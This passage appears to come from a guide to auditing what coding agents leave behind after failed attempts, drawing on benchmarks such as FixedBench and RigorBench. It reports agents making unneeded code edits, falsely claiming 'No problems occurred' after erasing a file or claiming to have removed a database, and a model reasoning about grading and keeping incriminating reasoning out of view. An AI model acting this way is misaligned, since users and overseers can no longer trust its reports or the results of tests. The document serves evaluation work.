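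Finally, the team can interrupt some runs after the agent has rented a database but before it has cleaned up. The team should first check whether the database expires by itself. It can then give the folder to a new agent, including a provenance record in half of the runs, and apply the same two measures to the new agent's cleanup. If the record helps, agents that have it should remove more residue than agents that don't, without deleting more of the user's files.

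Auditors should run each task several times with an instruction to clean up and several times without one. The difference in what the agent leaves behind shows how much its cleanup depends on the prompt.

### Agents that edit code nobody needed to change

The FixedBench benchmark tests whether agents hold back when asked to fix a bug that has already been fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and committed the correct fix before each run. The right response is to leave the program's code unchanged, though agents may still add tests, comments or documentation.

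Five models made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of the two correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
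| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

Simply telling the models to reproduce the bug didn't help. With the last two instructions, Sonnet was almost equally likely to recognise that the bug was already fixed (79.5% and 81.0%), but it edited the code less often when told it could leave the code unchanged. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

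The last instruction made agents more likely to leave a faulty fix in place. On 150 tasks with a faulty patch from a weaker model, Sonnet left the code alone in 70.7% of cases when it had only the bug report and in 81.3% when the instruction was added. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. This resembles the acceptance bias that Li and colleagues found in agents that inherited failed work. A cleanup instruction could have a similar effect, so a team that tells agents they may leave unfamiliar files alone should check whether the agents also start leaving behind files they created themselves.

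FixedBench's scoring program ignores much of what an abandoned attempt leaves behind, so it doesn't measure residue. It filters out files without a code extension and files with a test marker such as `test_` in the path, so a text file of notes or a scratch script called `test_cache.py` would not count against the agent. It also doesn't cover servers or databases. These exemptions make sense for a benchmark about unnecessary code changes, but a residue audit can't use them.

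### RigorBench and other partial measures

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) scores the way an agent works as well as its result. The benchmark has 100 tasks in five groups of 20. In one group, the first attempt is meant to fail, and in another, the tasks are impossible or ambiguous. Four harnesses ran the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 410 times in total.

Two of its seven measures bear on abandoned attempts. The recovery score is

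0.30 × 1/(1 + 0.2n) + 0.35 × s + 0.35 × (1 − t)

where n is the number of recovery attempts, s measures how varied the strategies were, and t is the share of tokens spent on failed attempts. If an agent needs two recovery attempts, gets full marks for variety and spends 30% of its tokens on failures, it scores 0.81. It gets the same score whether it leaves eight things behind or none.

To score intermediate states, the scoring program builds the project and runs its tests after each file change. The share of states that build counts for 40% of the score, the share without newly failing tests for 40%, and tidy commits for 20%. The score is useful for assessing interrupted runs, because an agent that keeps the project working most of the time is less likely to leave it broken when a session crashes. But temporarily broken code in a disposable copy harms nobody, and an agent may need to break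 something to test an idea.

| Harness | Recovery | Intermediate states | Overall process score | Task outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Superpowers | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Simple baseline | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Madiraju and Madiraju developed Agent-Rigor, the harness with the highest overall score, and acknowledge that the benchmark's design partly favours it. Most of its lead comes from planning, which it enforces. Its score for intermediate states is the lowest of the four, though the differences are tiny. Within a single harness, better process scores on a task didn't reliably go with better results.

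Other benchmarks check data outside the project. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 507 cases of business work such as returns and insurance claims. Its scoring program compares the final records with a correct version and detects duplicates and changes to unrelated records. An agent can use any method, but a second support ticket left by a failed attempt counts against it. This scoring covers leftovers in the simulated business system well, but not scratch files or servers.

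Benchmarks that don't score what an agent leaves behind often delete it. Between runs, *DDBench* (2026), which tests debugging of distributed systems, discards source changes and new files with `git checkout` and `git clean -fd`, returns the repository to its original commit if the agent moved it, and throws away the agent's container. Its developers could list these leftovers before deleting them and get a partial cleanup score with little extra work. The list would need to include ignored files, which `git clean -fd` doesn't remove, so the next agent could find them.

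### Comparing the agent's report with the record

Users base decisions on what the agent reports, so an audit should compare that report with the recorded changes. In one accident collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among the accident reports that showed when users noticed the harm, users noticed only later in 10% and were still unaware in 8%.

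The comparison should distinguish between leftovers the agent reported, leftovers it omitted, and leftovers it falsely claimed to have removed. The false claims are the most harmful because they give the developer a reason not to check. In the checkout case, the agent wrote in its closing message that it had removed the rented database. If the provider still lists the database, the developer may not find out, whereas they might have checked if the agent hadn't mentioned it.

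An agent can also misjudge which work is its own. In tests based on real coding sessions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own significantly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. A report from such an agent could list a colleague's file as the agent's scratch work, so the auditor has to check who made each file as well as whether it exists.

Sometimes an agent's report is accurate but the audit's records are incomplete. If the agent reports opening a support ticket that doesn't appear in the request log, it may have invented the ticket or opened it through a browser that the logging program didn't cover. The auditor should check with the provider before marking the report as false.

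An agent's report is hardest to get right when a tool's reply is unclear. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes tasks in which a change may or may not have taken effect, and its scoring program can check whether the agent duplicated the change and reported the true outcome. An honest "I don't know whether the charge went through" should score better than a confident guess, even if the guess is right.

### By-products, test awareness and cost

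Teams can reasonably disagree about what counts as residue. SE-ML's *Cleanup & Hygiene*, a guide to working with coding agents, lists temporary files, unused imports, commented-out code, outdated text and debugging artefacts. Some people would want to keep a commented-out line that explains a failed approach. A build cache is usually legitimate, but it can fill a disk, as Cursor's users found. The team should publish its list of exemptions and set a size limit for each. Two people could also independently classify a sample of changes. If they often disagree, small differences between models mean little.

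An agent may clean up better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cases in which the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Searching the model's written reasoning for such remarks isn't enough to rule this out, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. A better check is to compare cleanup in tests with cleanup in a sample of real sessions. An agent might, for example, remove 95% of its residue in tests but only 60% in real use.

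More realistic tests can help. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed the beginnings of real coding sessions and simulated tool replies that depended on outside systems. Another model, shown a real session and a simulated one, identified the real one only 52.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But OpenAI graded only the final turn of each replay, and a cleanup audit has to follow the agent from the failed attempt to the end of the job. In its work on long-running models, OpenAI argues that tests should be as long as real runs, and it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. An audit made up of ten-minute tasks could therefore miss leftovers that an agent forgets after several hours.

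Full recording is also slow. At 1 GB per second, calculating checksums for a 500 GB disk takes over eight minutes, and the audit above does it three times. A copy-on-write layer would avoid most of this work, because it already separates changed files from the rest. Request logs can contain passwords and customers' data, so the team has to restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period.

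In everyday use, a developer could run quick checks after every session, such as listing branches, processes, open ports and rented resources, and do full audits on only a random sample. The sample has to be large to show that accidents are rare. If 150 independent runs contain no wrongful deletion, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of similar runs would contain one. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a wrongful deletion.
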